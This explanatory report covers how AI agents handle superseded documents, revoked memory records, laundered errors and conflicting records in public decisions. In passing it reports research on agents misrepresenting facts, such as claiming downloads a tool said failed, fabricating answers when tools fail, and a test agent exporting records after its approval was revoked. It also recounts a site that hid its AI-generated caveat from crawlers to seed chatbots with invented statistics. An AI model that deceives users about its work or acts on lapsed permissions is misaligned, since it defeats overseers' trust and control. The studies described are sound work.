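An outdated document and its replacement recommend different things, so a model may prefer one for reasons unrelated to time. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues showed each model the old document twice for each of 50 reversed recommendations, with the same question and the same two possible answers. They changed only the evaluation date, from a day when the old recommendation still applied to a day after it was replaced.

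They measured how far the model's reliance on the document changed:

G = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after its replacement

A model that always switches at the right time has a G of 1, and one that ignores the date has a G of 0. If a model gave the old answer in 45 of the 50 cases before the change and 40 of the 50 after it, G would be 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

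| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, even the large models rarely switched from the old recommendation. Once the prompt also stated when that recommendation stopped applying, they switched almost every time. An end date is worth stating because it reduces the task to comparing two dates, which is much easier.

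An old document rarely contains the date it was replaced. A guideline published in 2015 can't include the date of a replacement that nobody had written yet, so the publisher has to add the date later or keep it in an index that the agent can read.

Asking a model whether a document looks outdated is unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Labelling a document as superseded also didn't stop the model from following it. Of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without a document, it got 35 wrong when a separate prompt told it to follow the outdated one.

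### The day somebody fetched the page

The date on a retrieved page may not reflect the age of its content. The revision date is when somebody last changed the text, and the collection date is when a program fetched it, so a page with a recent collection date can still be an old copy.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models distinguish the date a source was revised from the date it was collected. One question asks which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The model sees two Wikipedia revisions, one from August 2024 that gives the Columbus Blue Jackets and one from 8 July 2025 that gives the Boston Bruins. Both show their revision dates, so the model should clearly use the second. The researchers assigned one revision a collection date of 16 July 2025 and the other 17 July, then swapped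 the collection dates.

Across 595 such pages, five open models were 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less accurate when the older revision was the one whose collection date matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points when the models were told not to choose by collection date.

The best current models largely avoid this mistake. On the same 128 pages, the swap lowered the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by between 0.4 and 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The large losses in the open models occurred only when the collection dates were close to the date in the question. Oh and colleagues assigned the dates themselves, so their figures don't show how often this happens in practice. Still, a developer who uses a smaller model could keep the retrieval date in the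 agent's log for reviewers and leave it out of the text the model reads.

### Why similarity search mixes versions

Most retrieval systems turn each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Passages about the same subject have similar embeddings. Two versions of a rule cover the same subject in nearly the same words, so similarity alone may not distinguish the current version from the outdated one.

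In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) measured the similarity of 98 pairs of statements. Pairs that contradicted each other averaged 0.812, and pairs that expressed the same fact in different words averaged 0.800. Changing a timeout from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds alters only one number, while a rewording may alter most of the sentence. No similarity threshold can therefore separate a statement that repeats a stored fact from one that replaces it.

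Sometimes the correct version of a document ranks last in the search results. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked for the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a software library. The setting did not exist until version 2.1. The pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5 all describe it, so they matched the question better, and the page for 2.0 ranked last of seven. A question about a fee in a year when the town charged nothing could fail the same way, because the correct by-law would not mention a fee.

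Other questions can't be answered from a single page. If someone asks when a rule changed, the agent has to compare two versions of the rule, and the date of the change might not appear in either one.

### Sorting by date

The simplest remedy is to move newer documents up the list. Ahmed and colleagues tested this formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement wording

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest, and the last term is 1 if the text explicitly mentions a replacement. For each question, the system chose among one current and two outdated documents. With accurate dates, the formula lowered the failure rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points in tests with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o. This gain was modest, from rates of 61% to 70% down to 53% to 61%. Without dates, the gains were small, and in one case the formula made results slightly worse.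 With wrong dates, it never put the current document first.

The formula can also rank sources wrongly when their dates are accurate. Suppose a collection runs from 2016 to 2026. A by-law from 2021 that is still in force, with a similarity of 0.9, scores 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. A blog post from 2026 that repeats an abolished fee, with a similarity of 0.8, scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 and ranks first.

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that ranks passages by combining similarity with validity, confidence in the source and links to other records. Xu, a consultant, tested his own system on a small set of invented policies. It put the right passage first for 62.0% of questions, compared with 31.0% for similarity alone, and cut stale answers from 35.0% to 13.3%.

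His formula also has a flaw that would matter for law. By default, a valid record's time score halves every 30 days, while an expired record's is fixed at 0.05. After about 130 days, a valid rule therefore has a lower time score than an expired one. A law passed ten years ago and never amended would have a time score near zero.

Nam and colleagues come closer to the definition of staleness. They measure how far the time asked about lies from a clause's validity period:

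distance = 0 if s ≤ t ≤ e; otherwise the gap between t and the nearer end

If a clause was valid throughout 2022 and 2023, a question about June 2023 has a distance of zero, however old the clause is, and a question about 1 March 2024 has a distance of 61 days. The full formula also includes the gap between the question and the day the document entered the collection, so an old clause can still rank somewhat lower.

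This re-ranking improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 28.6%. Nam and colleagues tested it on their own benchmark, for which a language model wrote 12,000 questions about invented regulations. Every document came with the dates the method needs, which real web pages often lack. Re-ranking also can't recover a version that the original search missed.

### Searching within one version

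A stricter approach is to settle which version applies before searching the text. VersionRAG, the system that Stuhlmann and colleagues built, works as follows:

1. It labels every passage with its document and version, and links each version to the next.
2. It compares neighbouring versions and stores each difference as a separate entry.
3. When a question arrives, a language model works out whether it concerns the content of a version, the list of versions or a change between them.
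4. For a question about content, the system searches only the passages of that version. For a question about a change, it looks up the stored differences.

Stuhlmann and colleagues tested a system that organises documents by version and stores the differences between versions. They used 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about five amended UK Acts of Parliament. The system was the most accurate with every model they tried, and it reached 94.4% on the software questions with the best model. Organising the documents by version raised accuracy by 21 to 47 points over ordinary search. Storing the differences added another 21 to 36 points on questions about changes that no changelog mentions.

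The most useful result for a public body may be that the elaborate linked structure was not essential. A plain filter on document and version scored 85.5%, against 86.1% for the linked structure without the stored changes, a gap that could easily be chance. An office that labels each version of its rules has already done most of the work needed to set up such a filter. An agent can also use the amendment notes that some publishers add. In the legal set, a check of ten supposedly unstated changes found nine of them in the amendment notes of an earlier version.

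The system's designers wrote the test questions with a language model's help, though their check of 120 answers found only two clear errors. The method also depends on correctly identifying the version from the question. People who ask about law usually give a date, so the agent has to convert the date into a version. It can't assume that a higher version number means a later date, because publishers sometimes update an old edition after releasing a new one.

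Citations of the paper can themselves be out of date. Xu cites it for 58% accuracy with ordinary retrieval and 90% with the new method. The revised paper has new test sets and results, so anyone who copies those figures from Xu now is citing a superseded version.

### Retiring a replaced fact

An agent that collects facts over weeks or months has no publisher to label the versions. Yadav's product, MemStrata, labels them with a fixed rule. It splits a simple statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "session timeout", "is set to" and "1,800 seconds". If a later statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the program marks the old record as no longer valid and links it to the new one. Searches return only current records, but the old ones stay in storage for questions about the past.

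In four small tests, Yadav asked a model about values that had changed. With ordinary retrieval, it gave the old value for 15% to 40% of the questions. With MemStrata, Yadav's own product, it never gave the old value in three of the tests and gave it for 3% of questions in the fourth. The tests used only 90 questions, built from simple sentences, and one small model. On messier text, the step that splits up the statements worked only about 44% of the time.

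The rule also treats the last statement to arrive as the current one. An agent that read the 2026 by-law on Monday and the 2025 one on Tuesday would mark the 2026 fee as out of date. It could also replace one unemployment rate with another that uses a different definition, because both might have the subject "unemployment rate". For official records, the key would need to include the definition, area and reference period, and the agent should order by-laws and other rules by the date they took effect.

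An earlier version of Yadav's test marked old facts with the word "OUTDATED". He removed the mark because it made the test too easy, and the accuracy of one retrieval system fell by 14 points. A public body, or anyone else who runs a website, can help retrieval systems recognise an out-of-date page by writing "superseded" at the top.

### Revoked records that still reach the agent

Marking a record as out of date helps only if the system acts on the mark. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, examined five systems that store facts for agents between sessions. They gave each system a revoked company policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one forbade it.

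Graphiti and mem0 returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first in every scenario. Graphiti returns both by default. mem0 normally hides expired records, but the researchers had switched that filter off. Nine models then chose what to do, over 1,620 trials for each form of protection.

| Protection | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
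| A check on the action the agent had chosen | 18.1% |
| A filter that leaves revoked records out of the search | 0% |

The instruction had little effect because the agent received only the text of the two policies, not the database mark showing which one was revoked. Stronger models were not reliably safer either. GPT-5.5 took the unsafe action in 33.3% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 60.0% and the fast version of Grok 4 in 15.0%.

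The filter works only if the system has recorded the revocation. When the researchers supplied both policies as ordinary text and left the systems to detect the change, three of the five systems recorded no revocation in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded it in four. Zep recorded it in six but does not pass that record on to developers, so they cannot filter by it.

Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that checks each record when the agent reads it. The guard removes records marked as revoked. If any of the remaining records contradict each other, it withholds the older one when it can determine which that is. In systems that exposed the revocation marks, the guard prevented every unsafe action, as the simple filter had. With Zep, unsafe actions fell only from 364 to 315 of 810 trials. The guard also withheld some current records, including 8 of 25 in one test. An early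 version inferred a record's age from its place in the search results, and in one case it removed the current policy and raised the failure rate from 0% to 100%. The guard now keeps both records and reports the conflict when it can't determine which is older.

Permissions can lapse during a task. *AgentDoG2* (2026) includes a test case in which an agent gets approval to export a partner's records, a later status update revokes it, and the agent exports them anyway because it never checks again. Looking up the approval immediately before the export would prevent this.

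A lookup is not enough if the agent disregards the result. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents misrepresent facts they have in front of them, for example by claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that it does not exist. In the benchmark's long tasks, where facts change along the way, nine models behaved deceptively in 1.5% to 58.3% of cases under neutral conditions. Pressure, incentives and similar inducements raised this to 47.8–99.6%. The benchmark doesn't show how often agents knowingly act on lapsed permissions, but these rates are high enough that an ordinary program should block any action whose authorisation has expired, whatever the agent reports.

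### Whether AI judges notice a replaced document

Some developers have another model, called a judge, check an answer before the user sees it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges detect that an answer cites a replaced document. They used 48 cases in which one RFC replaced another. RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards, and their publisher keeps a complete index of which one replaced which.

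Each of the four judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, without the sentences that mention the replacement. In some tests they also saw a line from an amendment record. When that line was correct, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, as a simple lookup would have. The researchers then deleted half the entries to simulate an incomplete record. For the 24 replacements affected, the line now described the old document as "in force".

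| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer of the 24 faults with the incomplete record than with no record at all. Although the phrase "no replacement recorded" was true, it helped very little. The judges passed most of the missed answers without any comment.

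With the warning, three of the judges regained most of the detections they had lost, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 documents that a later document had updated but not replaced, the same number as when it had no record. However, the judges almost never objected when an answer cited the old document for a date before its replacement existed.

The ranking of the judges means little because the test used only 24 cases from one collection. In an earlier trial with different gaps in the record, Claude's catches had fallen by only one. But catches fell again for all four judges when Shah and colleagues deleted a different half of the entries. A developer could therefore separate the two checks by having a program look up the record and a judge compare the documents without seeing the record. If the results disagree, the agent should look for the missing entry.

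### A check for one rule

An agent can check whether a rule is out of date using four entries in its record: the date it was issued, the date it takes effect, what replaced it and when, and the date last confirmed, meaning the last time someone compared the record with the official register. The date last confirmed helps the agent distinguish a rule that hasn't been replaced from one that nobody has checked, which the incomplete record in the RFC test did not allow.

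Suppose a user asks on 5 December 2026 what a resident's parking permit costs. The agent finds three by-laws and a help page on the town's website, and checks the by-laws against the town's register the same day.

| Source | Fee | Date issued | In force from | Replaced by | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-law A | €60 | 14 November 2023 | 1 January 2024 | By-law B on 1 January 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
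| By-law B | €75 | 12 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | By-law C on 1 January 2027 | 5 December 2026 |
| By-law C | €90 | 17 November 2026 | 1 January 2027 | No entry | 5 December 2026 |
| Help page | €60 | 2 February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Never |

Let F be the day a rule took effect, R the day its replacement takes effect, C the day last confirmed and t the time asked about. The check has three possible results:

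| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Applies | F ≤ t < R or, if there is no replacement on record, F ≤ t ≤ C |
| Stale | t < F or t ≥ R |
| Unconfirmed | F is missing, or there is no replacement on record and t is later than C |

The agent would use it as follows:

1. Settle the time asked about. If the user is applying now for a permit that starts in January, the by-law has to say whether the date of application or the start date counts.
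2. Run the check on each source. For 5 December 2026, by-law B applies, A and C are stale, and the help page is unconfirmed.
3. Read the by-law that applies for exceptions, such as a clause that lets existing permit holders keep the old price.
4. If the only relevant source is unconfirmed, look in the register, enter the new date and run the check again.
5. Repeat the check just before paying, if the agent is going to buy the permit.

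The correct fee is €75, rising to €90 on 1 January. An agent that sorted the four sources by date would have put by-law C first and the help page second, but both give the wrong fee for the day in question.

Questions about other dates need other rows. For a dispute about a permit bought in March 2025, by-law A applies and the fee is €60. By-law C is unconfirmed for February 2027 because the town could still change it, so the agent should report €90 as the announced fee.

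An entry confirmed yesterday may have changed since, and how recent the confirmation must be depends on the rule. If a town changes its fees only in January and gives notice in November, a check from last week is good enough, but a permission that can be revoked at any moment needs a new check each time. The agent should also mention that the help page still shows €60, since the user may have seen that figure and expect to pay it.

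## How errors gain authority as they are passed on

A town can correct an outdated parking fee on its help page in minutes. It has much less control once a newspaper has printed the old fee and a forum has quoted the newspaper, because an agent will then find three pages listing the same wrong amount.

In error laundering, a doubtful figure comes to look reliable because later sources repeat it without its caveats or origin. This can happen without anyone lying or changing the figure.

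### One figure in five steps

Suppose a town's housing office tries out a new survey by visiting 50 homes in the harbour district, and finds 9 of them empty.

1. The office publishes the result, 18%, with a note that it comes from a trial in one district.
2. The press office writes a web page about housing and drops the note. The page gives 18% as the share of empty homes in the whole town.
3. A newspaper copies the figure from the web page and credits "the town".
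4. An agent preparing a briefing for the council finds the web page and the article, and writes that two sources confirm the figure.
5. The council saves the briefing in its document store. A month later, another agent retrieves it and uses the 18% to estimate the revenue from a planned charge on empty homes.

Every copy in this chain is exact, so a program that compared each number with its immediate source would find nothing wrong. But the area the figure supposedly covered changed, as did the number of sources that seemed to support it. Language models often give repeated text extra weight, which makes the false confirmation in step 4 more likely.

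The document store then hides where the information came from, so the second agent sees a council document with no sign that it rests on a trial survey of 50 homes. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents store unverified claims in shared memory and later treat them as premises.

### Circular citation

A claim can even become evidence for itself. In 2008, an American student invented the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to Wikipedia's article on the coati as a name people already used. Newspapers repeated it, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as its source for the name.

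In 2009, the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped the citations among 242 papers about whether a protein damages muscle in a rare disease. He found that papers with no data of their own had helped turn a hypothesis into an accepted fact by citing other papers.

AI search can fall into the same loop when it checks a reference. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar creates entries for papers it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a paper that doesn't exist can have an entry and collect citations. A model that searches the web for the paper may find pages that cite it and conclude that it is real.

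In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, uploaded two fake studies of a disease she had invented, bixonimania, to a site for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Within weeks, several chatbots described the disease as real, and Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000 people, according to NDTV's *Researchers invented a fake eye condition*. Peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake studies, Futurism reports.

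### A website of invented statistics

In March 2026, Metehan Yesilyurt launched StateGlobe, a website that looked like a commercial statistics portal. He works at Peec AI, a company whose customers want to appear in AI answers. In *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (2026), he describes combining 300 topics, mostly in digital marketing, with 200 countries and having a small OpenAI model write a page for each combination. The prompt asked for 2026 projections based on industry trends, and each page got five key statistics and some analysis. Generating all the pages took under 30 minutes and cost less than $10.

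In his later account, published in French as *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), he gives the total as 50,000 statistics and calls all of them deliberately false. "Baseless" would be more accurate, because the statistics were the model's unchecked guesses and some may be close to the truth.

OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, arrived within minutes. During one three-hour period it made more than 5,200 requests, compared with 11 from Google's crawler. ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages while ChatGPT is answering a question, made one request.

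Visitors could read in a box on the homepage that AI had written the site as an experiment. Yesilyurt encoded this text so that browsers would display it but crawlers could not read it, because he didn't want GPTBot to discount the content. From the first day, crawlers therefore collected the figures without the caveat.

He returned seven months later. In *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie*, Cornelißen (2026) lists the tools behind his traffic figures, which outsiders can't check. The table separates what the tools counted from what Yesilyurt found or inferred.

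| Finding | Basis | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT fetched the pages about 72,000 times in 30 days | Cloudflare's traffic data | How many questions this represents, and how many answers used a figure |
| ChatGPT sent over 10,000 visits to the site from March to October | Google Analytics | What the visitors did with the figures |
| More than 330 domains link to the site, including Shopify, DHL and Bluehost | Two link-tracking services | How many of them cite a figure |
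| The figures appear in an investment note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article, an Indian business publication and a research report from a Canadian community of influencers | Yesilyurt's own findings | Whether anybody made a decision based on them |
| ChatGPT led these writers to the figures | Inference | Whether they used another search tool |

The inference is plausible. Google indexed nearly the whole site within a week, but two updates to its search engine then made the pages almost invisible in its results, while ChatGPT kept fetching them. Still, the writers could have found the site while it was still visible on Google, or through one of the pages that linked to it. Yesilyurt tested no other chatbot.

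The traffic also suggests that few people looked at the source. The 10,000 visits over seven months averaged about 1,400 a month, or one for every 50 fetches in the latest month. The comparison is rough because one question can trigger several fetches and analytics tools miss some visits.

Yesilyurt calls the effect "citation laundering" and says that "every citation made it look more trustworthy". His article, published on Peec AI's blog, ends with advice on how companies can get into ChatGPT's answers by publishing statistics. Peec AI benefits if companies believe this works, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. Yesilyurt also acknowledges an ethical problem, that none of the people whose questions sent ChatGPT to his pages had agreed to take part.

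### Agents that rely on faulty tools

An agent that fetches a source doesn't necessarily use what it finds. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by giving 14 models a web search, a second agent that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations, then altering the results. For example, the search results for a question about Germany's chancellor named Olaf Scholz, who had already left office.

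| Tool | Final answers that contained the plausible error | The same, for questions the model had answered correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculation | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The right-hand column is more worrying, since an agent has to rely on search for questions it can't answer alone. All 14 models first answered correctly that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after seeing altered results. Even when the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, agents passed it on 12.6% of the time.

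Yang and colleagues gave each question one wrong answer and used it in every search, so an agent that searched again would have seen the same error and might have taken it for confirmation. This is harsher than most real searches, but it resembles a web where every page has copied the same mistake. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted the plausible error about half the time.

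Some agents questioned the tool's result in their written reasoning and even stated the correct answer, but then gave the user the wrong one, usually with no warning. Anyone who reads only the final answer doesn't see that doubt. Doubt is lost in the same way in step 2 of the laundering process.

Tools can also fail outright. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks, with tools failing in various ways across 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. In these cases, the agent had typically accepted the faulty data the first time it saw it, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and based its answer on that data.

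Even a tool that works can make a claim seem better supported than it is. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the evidence placed someone in an impossible location, and none of eleven models flagged this. Gemini 3 Flash called a tool that checked only the times, then reported that the timestamps were verified. That statement was true, but a later reader could easily shorten it to "verified".

### From agent to agent

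Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, took claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts and passed them along a chain of five agents. Each agent had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next, but none received evidence to verify it with. In some runs the agents received only the previous summary, and in others they received a record with separate fields for the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history.

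| Chain | Same meaning as the original, after agent 1 | After agent 5 | Unsupported additions, after agent 1 | After agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model throughout, text only | 74.7% | 62.7% | 20.7% | 31.1% |
| Five different models, text only | 93.5% | 31.3% | 6.0% | 59.0% |
| One model throughout, with fields | 98.1% | 97.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The last two columns give the average share of each summary's statements that had no basis in the original claim. In the mixed chain, most of these additions appeared at the fourth model, Mistral 7B. By the end, about a fifth of the summaries contradicted the original claim. The models were small, and because their order never changed, the experiment can't show whether Mistral or its position in the chain caused the errors.

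The fields seem to have helped a great deal, but the comparison did not isolate their effect. Agents with fields also had to return the claim as one entry in a structured record, which may have encouraged them to copy it rather than rewrite it. A claim that arrives unchanged is still unsupported, so the benefit depends on whether the next reader looks at the status field.

Removing the original source of an error doesn't necessarily stop the error from spreading. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents pooled evidence while one of them lied, and the honest agents kept relaying the false evidence after the liar had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less sure of the false answer but didn't lead it to the right one.

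### A published figure without records

Tracing a number can work, as Rodrigues and Vas (2026) showed with their own paper, *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications*. The June version reported how accurately models chose a tool as the number of available tools grew, and recommended a limit of 10 to 15 tools. It described the data as production records from the first quarter of 2025, with 200 conversation turns in each group.

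In October, Rodrigues and Vas published a correction. They could not trace the numbers to any production record, and found that somebody had typed them into the analysis script. Both models named in the analysis had come out after the quarter in which they had supposedly produced the data. Rodrigues and Vas withdrew the analysis, its chart, and everything that relied on them, including the recommended limit in the abstract and part of the conclusion. They left the paper's other measurements unchanged.

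An agent that traced the 10-to-15 limit back to its first publication would have reached the June version and found a date, a method and a sample size, which together look like good provenance. Only people with access to the company's records could establish that no data existed, but an outsider could have noticed that the dates were impossible. An agent can make that check with little effort by asking whether everything a source reports measuring existed at the time.

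### What the countermeasures cost

Following the citations back to the first publication is enough to expose the problem with most doubtful figures. In the StateGlobe case, it would have led to a page with no survey or method behind its numbers. Tracing takes time because the agent has to open several pages for each figure, and some citations lead to a paywall or a dead link. An agent could reserve full tracing for figures that affect the outcome and describe the others as untraced.

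In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a plain instruction to verify also reduced the adoption of errors from all three tools, while largely preserving accuracy when the tools were right. Kaynar and colleagues used a separate monitor that checked the agent's work against tool outputs and flagged what to fix. Correct results rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs.

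The agent should count the separate origins of a claim rather than the pages that repeat it. In the housing example, the web page and the newspaper article share one origin, so the briefing should have reported a single source. The agent will lose some real evidence this way. A page that names no source might rest on its author's own research, but an agent that can't tell has to leave it out of the count.

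Caveats are more likely to be passed on as data fields than as sentences. If the housing office publishes "area: harbour district" and "sample: 50 homes" along with the 18%, a program can be written to block multiplying the figure by the number of homes in the whole town. A field for checks should name what someone checked, such as "times only", because a reader who sees only "verified" could easily repeat Gemini's mistake.

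Agents lose some of these fields, though, when they have to fill them in. In the one-model chains, Cao and Dou found that agents preserved the complete record 84% to 94% of the time, depending on the stage. If failures at each stage were independent, only about 60% of records would come through all five stages intact. Having a program attach the fields, so the model doesn't have to copy them, would avoid these losses.

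An office can label the machine-written entries in its document store and set a rule that they may point to evidence but never count as evidence. Under that rule, the council's second agent would have had to open the sources behind the briefing. The rule makes good machine-written analysis slower to reuse, and entries that a person has edited are hard to classify. On the open web, the label depends on the publisher's honesty, and Yesilyurt deliberately hid his label from crawlers.

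### Correcting a claim and everything built on it

Suppose the housing office later discovers that five of the nine "empty" homes were under renovation and should have counted as occupied. The correct result is 4 empty homes out of 50, or 8%. The town can trace what the mistake affected using a dependency graph, which records the documents each document was based on. The graph in this example has six entries, including meter readings from the electricity company, which did not come from the survey.

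| Document | Based on | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial survey | 50 visits | 18% of homes visited in the harbour district | 8% of homes visited in the harbour district |
| Town web page | Survey | 18% of homes in the town | Figure removed, or given for the district only |
| Newspaper article | Web page | 18% of homes in the town | Town notifies the editor, who decides |
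| Agent's briefing | Web page and article | 3,600 of 20,000 homes, "confirmed by two sources" | Estimate and confirmation both withdrawn |
| Revenue estimate | Briefing | €1.8 million from a charge of €500 per home | Withdrawn until there is a figure for the town |
| Meter readings | Electricity meters | 5% of homes used no power for three months | No change |

Before the correction, five documents gave or relied on 18% and one gave 5%. But each figure came from a single original source, and the survey covered only one district.

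The town would use the graph as follows:

1. Start at the survey and follow the links forward, marking every document on the way as "under review". Agents should stop using these at once, before anyone has worked out the new figures.
2. Review the documents in order, so that nobody repairs the briefing while the web page under it is still wrong.
3. For each one, check whether the corrected source supports the statement with its caveats included.
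4. Leave documents that the links don't reach, such as the meter readings, as they are.

A program that skipped the third step and just replaced 18% with 8% would calculate 1,600 empty homes and €800,000 in revenue. Both numbers would look corrected, but they would still apply one district's result to the whole town. The program would need to restore the dropped caveat as well as correct the miscounted homes.

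The graph's usefulness depends on how complete and accurate its links are. If the second agent had not recorded that it used the briefing, the search would have stopped there and the revenue estimate would have stood. Recording links takes little effort when an ordinary program logs each document an agent opens, but the log will include documents that did not affect the result, so reviewers will get false alarms.

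Outside a single organisation, corrections are seldom passed on even once. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a check of about 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to studies that don't exist. Fabricated references had risen more than twelvefold since 2023, to 56.9 per 10,000 papers in early 2026. When the check was done, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted, he told the journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. The rate of fabricated references was about 57% higher in review articles, on which clinical guidelines often rely.

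The scale of the problem is disputed. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 across PubMed Central and three preprint collections. Even if all the papers in Topaz's check had the early 2026 rate, they would contain only about 14,000 invented citations. Both studies found a sharp rise, but they cover different collections and use different methods, so neither confirms the other's total.

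The housing office can't withdraw the newspaper story or the answers chatbots have already given, but it can keep the survey at its original web address, with the corrected figure first and the old 18% still visible beside it. An agent that traces the newspaper's figure back to the survey will then find the correction and recognise the 18% as the figure it was checking.

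## Decisions about people and places when records conflict

An inaccurate estimate of empty homes distorts a town's budget until somebody corrects it. An error in one person's record can remove her from the electoral roll or stop her pension, and she may find out only when the payment doesn't arrive. Formal decisions about a person, such as granting a benefit or confirming citizenship, are called determinations.

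Public offices often prepare determinations by comparing two databases and listing everyone whose entries differ. A mismatch is evidence that something may be wrong, but it isn't a finding, because it doesn't show which record is mistaken or even whether both describe the same person.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an office pays a benefit to one million people, and 500 of them are not entitled to it. A record check flags 99% of those 500 and 0.5% of everyone else.

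| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 495 | 5 | 500 |
| Eligible | 4,998 | 994,502 | 999,500 |
| Total | 5,493 | 994,507 | 1,000,000 |

Only 495 of the 5,493 flagged people, about 9%, are ineligible. The check rarely flags an eligible person, but there are so many eligible people that wrong flags outnumber right ones ten to one. If 50,000 of the million were ineligible, about 91% of the flags from the same check would be right. An agent that tells an official only that the check catches 99% of ineligible people would therefore mislead them.

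### How sure an office must be

Let p be the probability that a person is ineligible, C1 the cost of a wrongful denial and C2 the cost of a wrongful grant. Denying the benefit has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and granting it has an expected cost of p × C2. Denial is the cheaper choice only when:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a wrongful denial does 20 times as much harm as a wrongful grant, p must exceed 20/21, or about 95%, to justify a denial. A flag that puts p at 9% falls far short. An office that stopped paying everyone on the list would be acting as if a wrongful grant did at least ten times as much harm as a wrongful denial.

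How much evidence is needed depends on the action. Looking at another record does not harm an eligible person, so weak evidence can justify it. If each wrongful grant costs €1,000, the office could spend up to €90 per flagged person on a check that settles the matter, and keep paying the person during the check. For decisions about places, failing to act can do more harm than acting needlessly. If failing to warn a street about a flood is 20 times as harmful as a needless warning, the town should warn residents once the probability of a flood passes about 5%.

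Neither an agent nor its developer has the authority to decide how to weigh wrongful grants against wrongful denials. The office shouldn't decide alone either, because it pays for wrongful grants, while wrongful denials mostly hurt other people. Legislatures and courts already make such judgements, usually without numbers. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which corresponds to convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told agencies to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest.

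A single ratio can't cover everyone. A missed payment is an inconvenience to someone with savings, while someone else may lose their home over it. The harm of a lost vote is also hard to quantify. But publishing the ratio at least lets people dispute it, which they can't do when an agent's threshold is unstated.

### Two correct records and a false debt

Most of the best-documented failures involved ordinary database programs rather than modern AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, based its calculations on simple division.

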